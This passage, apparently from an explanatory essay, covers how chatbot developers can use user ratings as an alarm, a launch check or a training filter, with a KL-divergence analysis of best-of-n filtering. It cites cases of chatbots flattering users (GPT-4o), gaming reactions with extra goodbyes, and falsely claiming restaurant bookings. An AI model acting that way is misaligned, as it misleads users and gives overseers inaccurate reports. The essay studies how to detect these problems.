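Correcting the ratings used in training changes which replies the chatbot writes, which can change how ratings relate to quality. Meta's model of annotators' preferences for its social characters lost much of its accuracy in one month. In a health survey, by contrast, weighing people does not change how they report their weight the next year.

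Before paying for a full new sample, a developer can check for this by having experts judge 50 cautious replies from the new version that received a thumbs up. The old correction predicts that about 45 will be good, but in this example the experts would find about 30. She should then discard the old percentages instead of averaging them with the new ones, because the old ones describe replies the chatbot no longer writes. Facebook Reels surveys viewers every day, so it doesn't rely on a single old sample.

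### Ratings as an alarm, a launch check or a filter

A developer can also keep ratings out of the reward and use them instead to flag conversations for staff to read, to check a new version before release, or to filter the next version's training examples. The table shows the estimated effect of each use in four cases described earlier.

| Case | Alarm | Launch check | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI's extra goodbyes | Only if staff also investigate rises in hearts | No, because hearts went up | Would have slowed them |
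| Version 12 of Meta's social characters | Unclear | The live trial did catch it, through engagement | No, because the main reward came from annotators |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Only after release, through complaints | No, because users in the trial liked it | Would have slowed it |
| False restaurant bookings | Yes, once diners complain | Only if the trial lasts until the meal | Only with ratings given after the meal |

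Voluntary ratings work well as an alarm because an alarm needs only enough complaints from affected users, not a representative sample. If thumbs down rise from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent of messages, a million messages will receive about 1,200 instead of 1,000, while chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 90. Staff can then read the conversations to find out what went wrong. A false alarm wastes their time but doesn't change the chatbot.

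Cunningham and colleagues say that LinkedIn uses its members' reports to decide which posts human reviewers should see first. They also describe people who report or block others for strategic reasons, and platforms that limit how much such signals can count. A chatbot company would need similar limits if groups of users coordinated their thumbs-down ratings.

An alarm triggered only by complaints will miss replies that please users but harm them. The developer can catch more of these replies by also having staff investigate unusual rises in positive ratings. Staff who read a sample of the conversations behind Meta AI's extra heart reactions would have noticed the goodbyes in them.

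Launch tests tend to be too short. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms typically run them for one or two weeks. In one Facebook experiment, a random group of users received a feed with fewer safeguards against clickbait and other low-quality posts. They were more active than other users after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted sensational videos, watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was rising. A two-week test would probably have favoured the wrong choice in both cases. Keeping a small group on the old version for several months would reveal such reversals, and might also show whether users tire of compliments.

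Questions about overall satisfaction with a product are seldom sensitive enough to evaluate a launch. Even large changes to Facebook's ranking barely affected the answers. If an update raised the share of very satisfied users from 40 to 40.2 per cent, a test would need almost a million answers from each group to reliably detect the increase. Questions about particular experiences work better. Meta has asked Facebook and Instagram users whether they encountered bullying or misinformation in the past week. A chatbot company could similarly ask whether the assistant claimed to have done something it hadn't.

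A company could also let bad ratings stop a release without letting good ratings outweigh other concerns. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to resolve its testers' doubts about GPT-4o before release.

A filter does use ratings in training, but it limits how far one round can move the chatbot. Choosing the best of $n$ replies and training on them moves it by at most

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

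in KL divergence, or about 0.64 nats for the best of four. The style example needed at least 2.9 nats before style could vary three times as widely. However, if each new version reproduces what the filter chose and the scores stay the same, three rounds of choosing the best of four are equivalent to choosing the best of 64. That allows a movement of about 3.2 nats.

Removing only the worst replies changes the chatbot less. Dropping the bottom fifth moves it by $-\log 0.8$, or 0.22 nats, and ten such rounds move it by 2.2 nats. If Chai's results apply here, this method also relies on the more informative ratings, because avoiding bad replies mattered more in those results than finding the best ones. But people seldom give flattery a thumbs down. If a tenth of replies are flattering and the filter removes none of them, their share rises to 12.5 per cent after one round and 15.6 per cent after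 two.
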